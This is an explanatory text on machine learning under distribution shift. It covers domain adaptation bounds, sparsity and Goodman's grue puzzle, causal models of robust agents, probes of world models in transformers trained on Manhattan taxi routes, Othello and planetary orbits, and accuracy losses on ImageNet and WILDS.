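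Even under strong assumptions, a learner may need a great deal of data. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the total sample required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even when a small set of rules includes one that is perfect in deployment. They also show that, in some settings, most of that sample can be unlabelled deployment inputs, which are often much cheaper than labels.

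Labelled training data cannot always replace a sample of deployment inputs. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* describes three points in a row whose correct labels are 1, 0 and 1. A rule that splits the row once can label at most two of them correctly. Only the middle point and one end occur in deployment, so a suitable split would label both correctly. Without a sample of deployment inputs, the learner has to guess which end occurs, and if it guesses wrong, it mislabels half the deployment cases.

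### When one irrelevant pixel changes

The bound can also fail to give a guarantee when hardly anyone would expect the change in conditions to matter. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. In deployment, that pixel is yellow.

But another rule names the right animal when the pixel is red and the wrong one when it is yellow. It agrees with the ordinary cat-or-dog rule on every training photograph and disagrees on every deployment photograph. A neural network can represent both rules about equally easily. If H contains both, their rate of disagreement goes from 0 in training to 1 in deployment, so the divergence is 2, its maximum. The ordinary rule is right everywhere, so λ is zero, but the bound is still at least 1 and therefore doesn't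 limit the error rate in deployment.

The bound is correct here, because it covers every rule in H and the swapping rule has a training error of 0% and a deployment error of 100%. A useful guarantee must therefore distinguish the two rules by something other than training error. Aaronson and colleagues consider a small divergence far too strong a requirement and say that practical cases virtually never meet it. They look instead for a condition that ignores changes in irrelevant features.

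### Matching only the features that the rules use

The weight ratio measures how badly the training data can under-represent what happens in deployment. The ratio ρ(ε) is the lowest value of P(E)/Q(E) among events E that make up at least a share ε of deployment cases, where P(E) is the event's share of training cases and Q(E) is its share of deployment cases. For example, when the clinic started to take referrals, the share of patients with a cough rose from 20% to 60%, so P(E)/Q(E) for that event was 1/3.

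The weight ratio limits how much more often a rule can be wrong in deployment than in training. Suppose some rule in H is always right in both settings, and let E be the event that a learned rule h gets a case wrong. If ρ is 1/3, a rule that is wrong on 3% of deployment cases must be wrong on at least 1% of training cases. Such a rule is unlikely to fit a large training sample perfectly, because the chance of 1,000 right answers in a row is at most 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004.

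A larger set of candidate rules requires a larger training sample, because more of the rules can fit by luck. The standard measure of a set's richness is its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs for which the set contains a rule for every possible pattern of answers. Up to a logarithmic factor, a training sample of order d/(ερ) is enough to keep the deployment error below ε for every rule that fits the sample perfectly.

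This does not yet help with the cats and dogs, because a yellow pixel never occurred in training, so ρ is 0 and no sample is large enough. The main theorem therefore compares P and Q on only part of the input. Each input has n features, the true rule f depends on at most k of them, and the learner considers only rules that depend on at most k. Let A be the set of features that either f or the learned rule h uses. Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features in A. So if every combination of values for those features is as common in deployment as in training, h is equally accurate in both. The remaining features can change in any way, even to values that never occurred in training.

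The training sample needs to be of order

(d + k log n)/ε

again up to a logarithmic factor, where d is now the VC dimension of the rules for any fixed choice of k features. The k log n is the price of not knowing which features matter. There are at most n^k ways to choose k features, and the sample size grows with the logarithm of that number. For k = 10, the term is about 69 with a thousand features and 138 with a million. If the distributions on A match only roughly, with a weight ratio of at least r, the required sample grows by a factor of about 1/r.

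Matching P and Q only on the features of the true rule would not be enough. Suppose that the right answer is always x₁, and that x₂ is 0 in every training case. The rule x₁ XOR x₂, which gives 1 when exactly one of the two is 1, then fits the training data perfectly. If x₂ is 1 throughout deployment, this rule is always wrong, even though the distribution of x₁ is unchanged. The theorem does not cover this rule, because the rule uses x₂ and x₂ has changed. It does cover the rule that uses x₁ alone, and a learner limited to k = 1 could not have picked the XOR rule.

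This is a modern form of a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Something is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. All the evidence that emeralds are green is equally evidence that they are grue. Goodman argued that we can't reject grue for being more complicated than green, because which idea is more complicated depends on vocabulary. For people whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" (blue until 2030 and green afterwards), "green" would be the complicated idea, since it means grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards.

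Aaronson and colleagues treat this as a problem with two features: the time t, and e, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. To predict whether a stone is green, the ordinary hypothesis uses only e, while the grue hypothesis uses both features. A learner that may use only one feature therefore picks the ordinary hypothesis. But this result depends on the choice of features. If e is replaced with a feature g that equals e before 2030 and 1 − e afterwards, the grue hypothesis needs only g, while the ordinary one needs both g and t. The researchers therefore explicitly assume that experience comes already divided into distinguished features, such as what people see and what they hear.

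### Limits of the sparsity assumption

That premise is doubtful for a neural network, whose first layer often mixes all the inputs together. Aaronson and colleagues therefore prove another version for rules that depend on a few directions in the input space instead of a few individual features. Rotating the coordinates leaves such rules equally simple, but the new version can require a sample that grows in proportion to n instead of log n. The new version also does not solve Goodman's puzzle, since no rotation turns e into g.

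Sparsity also does not favour core features over spurious ones. In the cow and camel example, the background rule is as sparse as the shape rule and fits the training data better. Neither rule is always right in this example, so the relevant theorem is a version for imperfect rules, which bounds the deployment error by (opt + λ)/r + ε, where opt is the lowest training error of any rule in the set. For the two-rule set, opt is 0.10, λ is 0.50 and r is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, so the bound is at least 1.4. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the background rule, which is wrong 90% of the time in deployment.

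A developer can sometimes find out which features the learned rule uses, but usually not which features the true rule uses. The possibility of identifying the learned rule's features is one reason to examine them when assuring a model. The theorems also concern how much data would be enough, and do not give an efficient algorithm for finding the relevant features or directions.

Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the idea with US census data. In each of five runs, they trained models on 80% of 81,451 Californians to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They then tested the models on the other 20% and on 58,797 people in Texas. The data had 711 columns, and a penalty on the weights controlled how many columns each model used. The figures below are balanced accuracies, which are the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else.

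| Columns used (average of five runs) | Held-out Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.2% | 83.3% |
| 42 | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Models with more than about 100 columns score almost the same on the Californian test, but their accuracy in Texas eventually drops by nearly ten points as the number of columns grows. The models with more columns used ones whose distributions differed more between the states. This fits the theory but does not test its condition, because the researchers compared the columns one at a time, not in combination, and nobody knows which columns the true rule uses. Data preparation may also have added to the drop, since categories that occurred only in California became columns of zeros for Texas.

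### One set of data, two causal explanations

When the relevant features become more or less common, the best response can depend on what caused the change. Suppose the task is to guess one binary variable, Y, from another, X. In training, each variable equals 1 in half of cases, and the two agree in 80% of cases, so the best rule is to guess that Y equals X. In deployment, X equals 1 in 74% of cases.

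Suppose first that X causes Y, as a habit might cause a disease. The habit has spread, but its effect is the same as before. When X = 0, the chance that Y = 1 is still 20%, and the best guess is still 0.

Now suppose that Y causes X, as a disease causes a symptom, and that the disease has spread from 50% of people to 90%. The symptom still appears in 80% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it, so the share of people with the symptom is now 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, or 74%. Of the 26% without the symptom, the share with the disease is 0.9 × 0.2/0.26, or 69%, so the best guess for Y when X = 0 changes from 0 to 1.

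| | X causes Y | Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | X = 1 rose from 50% to 74% | Y = 1 rose from 50% to 90% |
| Frequency of X = 1 in deployment | 74% | 74% |
| Chance that Y = 1 when X = 0 | 20% | 69% |
| Best guess when X = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Error of "Y equals X" | 20% | 20% |
| Error of "always guess 1" | 35.6% | 10% |

The developer cannot distinguish the two cases from training data, however much there is, because both produce the same frequencies for the four combinations of X and Y. Unlabelled deployment data do not help either, because X = 1 in 74% of them in both cases. The old rule is 80% accurate in both cases, but the developer cannot know whether switching to "always guess 1" would halve the error or raise it by more than 15 points. This is the choice between a correction for covariate shift and one for label shift, and here it depends on a causal question.

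A few labelled cases from deployment would usually be enough to tell whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Among ten labelled cases with X = 0, about two would have Y = 1 if X causes Y, and about seven if Y causes X. Another way to find out would be to set X by hand and see whether Y changes.

To respond correctly, a system needs information about which variable was altered directly, as well as the direction of causation. Suppose that Y does cause X, but that X comes from an instrument that has started to report 48% of its zeros as ones. Once again X = 1 in 74% of cases. This time the disease has not spread, a reading of 0 still means a 20% chance of disease, and the right guess at X = 0 is still 0.

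### What a system that copes with every change must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) generalise the example into a theorem in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. They define an agent as anything, including a classifier, that observes some inputs and makes a decision with the aim of scoring well on a known objective. A causal model consists of a graph showing which variables directly affect which others, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. An intervention changes a variable from outside, for example by fixing its value, shifting it or adding noise. The agent's regret is how far its average score falls below the best possible average in the changed environment.

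According to the theorem, if an agent makes optimal decisions under every intervention of this kind and every random mixture of them, its decisions determine the causal model of all the variables that affect its score. If its regret is small but not zero, its decisions determine an approximate model, which may lack weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can work out decisions with low regret.

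The proof recovers the model by finding where the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent with no inputs has to guess whether a machine will fail, which happens with an unknown probability q above one half. Someone prevents the failure with probability p and tells the agent what p is. The chance of failure becomes (1 − p)q, and an optimal agent switches its guess from "fail" to "not fail" when this drops below 0.5. If it switches at p = 0.375, then q = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Richens and Everitt recover the other probabilities and the graph by mixing interventions on other variables in a similar way.

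In this theorem, "learned" therefore means that an outsider could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions. The agent need not store the model in a recognisable form or reason with it.

Several assumptions limit what the theorem covers:

- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its score. This holds for most prediction tasks but excludes the lender whose applicants changed their shoes, as well as most problems of control. Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the proof to such cases.
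- The agent knows which intervention has taken place. This makes its task easier, so any knowledge that it needs here it would also need if nobody told it. But an agent that does well under announced changes may fail under unannounced ones, as with the faulty instrument.
- The best decision depends on the environment. If one decision were always best, the agent would not need to know anything.
- The result holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced ones, such as those where a variable affects how much the score varies but never its average.

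The requirement to cope with every such intervention on every relevant variable, including variables the agent never observes, is by far the most demanding. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a particular treatment. To make good decisions there without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. An agent that copes with only a few kinds of change may need much less causal knowledge, but the theorem doesn't establish how much. It also doesn't require an agent to handle changes that are not naturally interventions, such as a biased selection of cases, which was the problem with the startup's blood samples.

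For actual systems, the theorem may be most useful in reverse. A model that has not learned how the relevant variables affect each other must do badly under some intervention, although the theorem does not identify which one. If the training data fit several causal graphs, as in the X and Y example, no training method can identify the right one without further assumptions or data. Unlabelled deployment inputs can supply the missing information when someone knows which variable changed. For example, if Y changed and the frequency of X moved as a result, then Y must affect X.

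### Agents that pursue goals in several steps

The 2024 theorem does not cover agents whose actions change their environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies how such agents handle new goals rather than new environments. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe all of them, and that the probability P of a given action leading from one state to another never changes. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The paper also assumes that, for every such goal, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

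From the decisions of such an agent, an outsider can estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method again uses the agent's choices, this time between two incompatible ways of achieving a goal. The agent's choice is evidence of which way is more likely to succeed. For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent that is optimal for goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. The same bound holds for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, if it can handle goals of up to 501 steps. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

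Rare events are an exception. For a transition with P = 0.01, the same optimal agent with 51-step goals could be off by 0.02, twice the probability itself, so it may contain almost no information about how likely that transition is. Richens and colleagues also prove that for agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action, even optimal decisions need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

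They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models still had a low average error, and it shrank roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem does not cover environments that the agent can only partly observe, which include most real ones.

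Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose the state of an environment consists of two variables, X and Y, and X affects Y within a single time step. The transition probabilities give the likelihood of each combination of X and Y after each action, and an agent that knows them can plan perfectly for any goal in that environment. But the same probabilities almost always fit an environment where Y affects X instead. The agent needs to know which is true only when something outside the system changes X or Y.

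## Whether accurate predictors contain an accurate model of their environment

Richens and colleagues' theorems describe what a system must have learned if it can handle every change or goal of a given kind. Nobody can check that condition for a real network, so experimenters start with a network that already predicts well and look inside it for a world model, which is a learned internal account of an environment's states and how they change. Most experiments use an environment that people understand completely, such as a street map or a planet's orbit, so that any model found in the network can be compared with the true one.

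Three questions are easy to confuse: whether a network represents its environment, whether its predictions depend on that representation, and whether they stay accurate when conditions differ from those in training. A network represents its environment if an outsider could read the current state from its internal activity, but it can do so without using the representation. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a random walk over a grid of unrelated words. The models' internal activity came to mirror the grid, but the models often failed at simple tasks that required using the grid.

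Accurate predictions do not prove that a network contains a model of its environment. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, but hardly anyone would say that it had a model of the game. They propose that a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, converts its internal activity into the state of the world. They count that model as learned only if no equally simple function can get the same result from the raw input.

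### Why legal moves are weak evidence

A common test of whether a network has an accurate model of a game is how often its top prediction is a legal move. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a variant of Connect-4 to show that a high score on this test can be weak evidence of such a model. Two players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full, and nobody wins early. The state of the game is the number of disks in each column, and a move is legal if its column has room.

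Suppose a model always gives each of the seven columns a probability of 1/7, whatever the board. If a column has room for 1,000 disks, it can contain any number from 0 to 1,000, so the share of boards with no full column is (1,000/1,001)⁷, or 99.3%, and every move on those boards is legal. The model therefore passes the test almost perfectly, although it contains no information about the board.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model whose next-move predictions are exactly right after every possible sequence of moves has recovered the rules. But a model that is almost always right may be far from recovering them, because two different boards can allow the same moves for the next hundred turns before they differ. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, guarantees that some sequence of moves is legal from one state but not from the other, so a good test has to use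 sequences long enough to reach that difference.

The researchers built two such tests. In both, a model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. The compression test compares two routes that lead to the same state. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so the model should accept the same continuations after each. Its score is the share of cases in which it does. The distinction test compares routes to two different states, using the shortest continuations that are legal from only one of them. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after the route where they are legal and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the continuations the model accepts after only one route that are in fact legal after only that route.

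Both tests are necessary. A model that always spreads its probability evenly accepts every continuation from any board, so its compression is perfect but its distinction recall is zero.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example was a taxi ride written as a pickup point, a destination, a series of moves such as "north" or "southwest", and an end marker. Vafa and colleagues trained three transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next item. One learned from the shortest routes, another from "noisy" shortest routes, for which the researchers had randomly altered the street lengths to imitate traffic, and the third from random walks.

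By the usual standards, all three models did very well. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal, and for new pairs of pickup points and destinations, between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were legal. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activity, correctly identified the current intersection in 91% of cases for the shortest-route model, 92% for the noisy-route model and 99% for the random-walk model.

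The new tests gave much lower scores, with one exception.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

To test whether this matters in practice, the researchers introduced detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with another legal move that still left a way to reach the destination in time. They picked the replacement at random or, in a harsher version, picked the legal move the model ranked lowest. The table shows the share of routes that remained legal throughout.

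| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% | 75%, lowest-ranked move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% | 51% |

In the 1% column, the share of legal routes fell by 30 points. An average ride in the shortest-route data has about 38 moves, so a 1% chance of a detour at each move affects roughly a third of rides. The two figures are close, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route illegal.

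The random-walk model was far more robust, but Vafa and colleagues concluded that it too lacked a coherent map. They generated routes for 6,400 pairs of points and used an algorithm to reconstruct a street map from them. This map had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. To check whether a few errors could have caused this, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

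Training data made a similar difference in the board game Othello. A model trained on synthetic games did well on the compression and distinction tests and played almost perfectly after forced detours. A model trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed as soon as it faced detours.

The taxi evidence counts against the explanation that the random-walk models had more data. The noisy-route model was as large as the random-walk model and, counting repeated passes, trained on more text (about 8.4 billion items compared with 4.7 billion). *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) reports the same contrast in a much smaller world, a four-by-four grid whose squares had new names in every example. A network trained on random walks predicted legal steps on five-by-five grids with 98.3% accuracy. A network trained to find shortest paths was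 perfect on its own task but solved only 3.6% of the problems that required crossing a five-by-five grid. A likely reason is that the next turn on a shortest route is often predictable from the direction of the destination, whereas a random walk can turn into any available street, so predicting it well requires information about which streets there are.

### Inside the random-walk model

All the taxi tests except the linear probe use only the model's output. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of the same random-walk model. They averaged this activity over many visits to each intersection, then, on new rides, checked which intersection's average the current activity most resembled. At the best layer, this method was correct at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

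A map also needs to show which intersections the streets connect. For each direction of travel, the researchers trained a probe to predict which intersection a move would lead to, then tested it at intersections left out of training. The probes were right in 89.2% of cases, compared with 0.03% when the researchers shuffled the answers.

To test whether the model used this information, the researchers edited it. In each test scene, the taxi was at one of two intersections that were each one move from the same destination, but in different directions. The researchers subtracted that intersection's pattern from the network's activity and added the other's. If the next move depends on the represented position, the model should then choose the correct move from the other intersection. It did so in 93% of 200 scenes, compared with none when they made no edit and 8% when they added the pattern of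 a random intersection.

Another part of the activity encodes the direction of the destination. Removing it left at least 99.5% of moves legal, but the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. Making legal moves and reaching the destination therefore depend on different parts of the network.

The model made illegal moves because its patterns for different intersections overlap. It has to represent more than 4,500 intersections, but most of the variation between them lies in only 244 dimensions. When the signal for the true position is weak, noise can make another intersection's pattern the strongest, and the model may then choose a move that is legal there but not at the true position. Most of these mix-ups don't cause illegal moves, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns.

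The position signal became especially weak when a taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides met this description, compared with 5.4% in the routes used to draw the map, which covered much longer distances. In the researchers' own set of such routes, these positions accounted for 57.4% of the rides that ended in an illegal move. The change from ordinary rides to these longer routes is a covariate shift, since the legal moves at each intersection stayed the same and only the mix of situations changed.

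Detours have a similar effect, because the model's lowest-ranked move usually leads away from the destination. In 10,000 rides with the harsher detours at 75%, the model made an illegal move in 25.6%, stopped at the destination in 63.6% and stopped somewhere else in 10.7%.

Beckmann and colleagues also challenge the compression test. They inspected 146 pairs of routes, each pair leading to the same intersection. Although 94 pairs failed the test, the network's activity correctly identified the shared intersection after both routes in every pair. When they kept pairs of routes fixed and only moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. A pair passes only if 30 sampled continuations all clear the 1% threshold at every move. For distant destinations that means about 2,500 moves, so occasional errors late in a ride can make a pair fail even if the model had the starting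 position right.

### What the re-analysis changes

Only the models trained on random walks have the accurate map. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same measurements on the other taxi models and on two narrower networks that another team had trained on the random-walk data. The columns below address whether a model represents its position, uses it and copes with a shift.

| Model | Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | Intersections where edits usually redirect the next move | Rides that reach the goal despite 75% harsh detours |
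|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 14.9% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest routes | 17.1% | 16.9% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, original | 99.6% | 94.0% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, narrower network | 99.7% | 88.5% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, narrower network with extra objective | 99.9% | 87.1% | 78.5% |

For the models trained on shortest and noisy routes, the re-analysis supports the original verdict. The 12.7% figure and the linear probe's 91% accuracy need not conflict, because the newer method measures something different, setting a threshold for each intersection and using averages instead of a trained classifier. In a separate check on the shortest-route model, a trained probe was right 92.3% of the time, but edits based on it redirected the next move in only 20.5% of tests, compared with 2.5% without an edit. The taxi's position could be decoded from this network, but the network's moves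 depended only weakly on the information the probe decoded.

For the random-walk model, the two teams partly disagree about what counts as having a map. Under Vafa and colleagues' definition, a model has recovered its world only if it accepts all legal sequences and no others, and this model clearly has not. Beckmann and colleagues hold that the model has a faithful map but sometimes fails to track its position on it. Their account may also explain the strange drawing of Manhattan, because confusion between particular intersections produces systematic errors that random mistakes at the same rate would not reproduce.

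The new explanation is well supported but incomplete. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the true position after every move, the share of successful detour rides rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691. Most of the shortfall remained on both measures. A better-designed edit might remove more of it, or the model might have other faults. The probe also failed to read about a tenth of the street connections, but this could be a limit of the probe rather than the map.

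Some of the original failures came from how the model was trained. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained the narrower networks on the same random walks, but for six passes through the data instead of one. With 75% random detours, 85% of routes were legal, up from 74% in the original experiment. Adding an objective that trains the network to predict its own next internal state raised this to 95%. The benefit looks smaller under the harsher detours, at only one percentage point. The original random-walk model does about as well as the narrower ones on the internal measures but worse under detours, so an accurate map is not enough for reliability.

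A model with a wrong map needs better information about the streets, while one that loses track of its position on long rides may need more long rides in its training data. Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding long rides but did not try it.

### Testing how a model learns something new

A year after the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues used a different method, the inductive bias probe, in their work on planetary orbits. The probe gives a trained network a few examples of a new task and examines how it generalises from them. If the network has learned how an environment works, it should generalise in a way that fits that environment.

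One of their test environments is a line of five positions. A sequence of moves (left, right or stay) starts at position 1, so "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both end at position 3. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on this new task, training it a little further on 100 labelled sequences. They record its predictions for other sequences. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, starting from the original network each time.

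The probe measures whether the network respects state, meaning that it gives the same prediction for sequences that end in the same position. It also measures whether the network distinguishes state, meaning that it does not consistently give the same prediction for sequences that end in different positions. A network that predicted 0 for everything would score perfectly on the first measure and fail the second. On both scales, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

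On the five-position line, a transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, even though its top predictions in ordinary use were all legal. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence step by step and updates a running summary, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same measures. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. It was more likely to separate two boards if their legal moves differed, so the researchers suggest that such networks partly group boards by legal moves instead of representing the whole board. The random-walk taxi model also grouped intersections by legal moves, but it still represented each one individually, so grouping alone does not show that a network lacks a map.

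The Othello results also show that a low score on the probe does not mean that earlier training taught a network nothing about the environment. A transformer with no earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the probe's two measures, as well as or better than the trained one. Yet the trained network was far better at learning new facts about the board. It learned to identify which colour had more tiles with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. Across ten networks (five types, each with and without earlier training), Vafa and colleagues report correlations with a size of 0.46 to 0.97 between such transfer and a combination of the two measures. They do not give the direction of the correlations, but their scores imply that networks with a better combined score learned the new tasks less well.

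### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. On new solar systems its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

In Newtonian mechanics, the state of such a system consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of this state, and compared it with a method that received the state directly. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

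They then asked for the force itself. Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After fine-tuning on the forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that its predictions implied. Five samples of predictions gave five different laws, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and in another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same search recovered the correct law in all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method that had the true state.

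That comparison was somewhat unfair because the simple method had the planets' masses and the network did not. In the main simulations, planets do not affect one another and the sun hardly moves, so a planet's mass affects the force on it but not its path. The network therefore had to infer the mass from two force values that the researchers supplied for each test orbit.

This cannot explain all the failures. In the solar system test, the researchers scaled the forces within each orbit, which makes the planet's mass irrelevant, but the predictions were still poor. They also tried systems of two bodies with similar masses, whose joint motion does reveal the masses. The implied law for those systems was m₁/eʳ, which is simpler than the others but equally wrong.

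### Fitting an ellipse or computing a force

Liu and colleagues studied why the network had failed and how to fix it. They attribute the failure partly to how the network received positions. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, like a word. The network therefore started with no information about which bins were close together and had to learn this from data. In the published network, the best linear estimate of a coordinate from these symbols had an R² of only about 0.86. Because gravity depends on distance, Liu and colleagues think this prevents the network from learning Newton's law. That may be too strong, because the network predicted positions extremely accurately and so must have kept precise information about location in some form.

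Using fewer bins helps, and so does supplying the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But with ordinary numbers, small errors build up because the network uses each prediction as input for the next, and the predicted planets soon fall into the sun or fly away. The researchers largely prevented this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, networks using ordinary numbers predicted better than those using bins at every amount of training data they tried.

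Better predictions still did not produce Newton's account. What made the difference was how many past positions the network could see. If the time step Δt is short, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Predicting a planet's next position from its last two requires only one more quantity, its acceleration, which is the force on the planet divided by its mass. Someone with 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve.

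With a window of two positions, linear probes could recover the force from the network's internal activity with an R² of about 0.999, but the parameters of the ellipse with an R² of only about 0.9. With a window of 100 positions, the R² was about 0.998 for the ellipse and about 0.9 for the force. Liu and colleagues call the short-window network Newtonian and the long-window one Keplerian.

The Keplerian network, which fits ellipses, also predicted future positions more accurately, because an estimate based on 100 points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between the two networks by test error would pick the Keplerian one.

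The follow-up only partly answers the original experiment. Every simulated planet orbited the same fixed sun, so the pull on it depended only on distance and there were no masses to learn. Linear probes also show what information an outsider can read from a network, but not whether the network's predictions depend on that information. The taxi study used edits to settle that question, but the evidence about orbits comes only from probes.

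It is also unclear which network would predict better under new conditions. Liu and colleagues speculate that learning the mechanism is necessary for generalising far beyond the training data, but they did not test this. Suppose both networks had to predict orbits around a heavier sun. The short-window network would compute too weak a force, and its two input positions would not be enough to determine the sun's mass. The long window would contain that information, but training would not have taught the network to use it.

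## How much accuracy prediction systems lose in new places and times

Liu and colleagues did not test their two networks under new conditions, but other researchers have tested thousands of models this way. The loss in accuracy ranges from almost nothing to all of a model's advantage over guessing.

### Repeating the ImageNet test

By 2019, researchers had used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to compare image classifiers for almost a decade. That year, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set of 10,000 photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took the photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels using the original instructions.

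Accuracy was roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test set than on the old one. The model that did best on the old set dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues equate the loss with about five years of progress in the field.

With 10,000 pictures, the new test was too large for chance to explain the drop. Each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This is evidence against overfitting to the heavily reused old test set, which should have left newer models, tuned longest against the old pictures, with little gain on the new ones. The remaining explanation is a difference between the two sets of pictures. Keeping only the easiest candidate images for the new test brought scores back almost exactly to their original level.

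A lower score can therefore mean that the new cases are harder for any model, even one trained on cases just like them. The ImageNet experiment does not separate the effect of this difficulty from the effect of unfamiliarity.

### New hospitals, cameras and regions

One way to separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the new cases is to train a second model partly on data from the new setting and test both models on the same cases. If the second model does much better, difficulty alone doesn't explain the first model's loss of accuracy. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) used this comparison where there was enough data. The benchmark contains ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, and the table shows six of them.

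| Task and change of conditions | Measure | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Same test cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides, new hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% | No |
| Animals in photographs, new cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | No |
| Land use in satellite images, later years | Accuracy in worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% | Yes |
| Wheat heads in photographs, new continent | Average accuracy across locations and times | 63.3% | 49.6% | Yes |
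| Genetic changes in cell images, new laboratory batches | Accuracy | 39.8% | 29.9% | Yes |
| Code completion, new software projects | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4% | 67.9% | No |

(Macro F1 combines missed animals and false identifications into one score per species, then averages over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.)

For the satellite images, a model trained on some data from the later years scored 16 points higher on the same pictures, so the lack of such training data explains that gap. The cause of the 23-point gap between hospitals is less certain, because the two scores come from different slides and results at the new hospital varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

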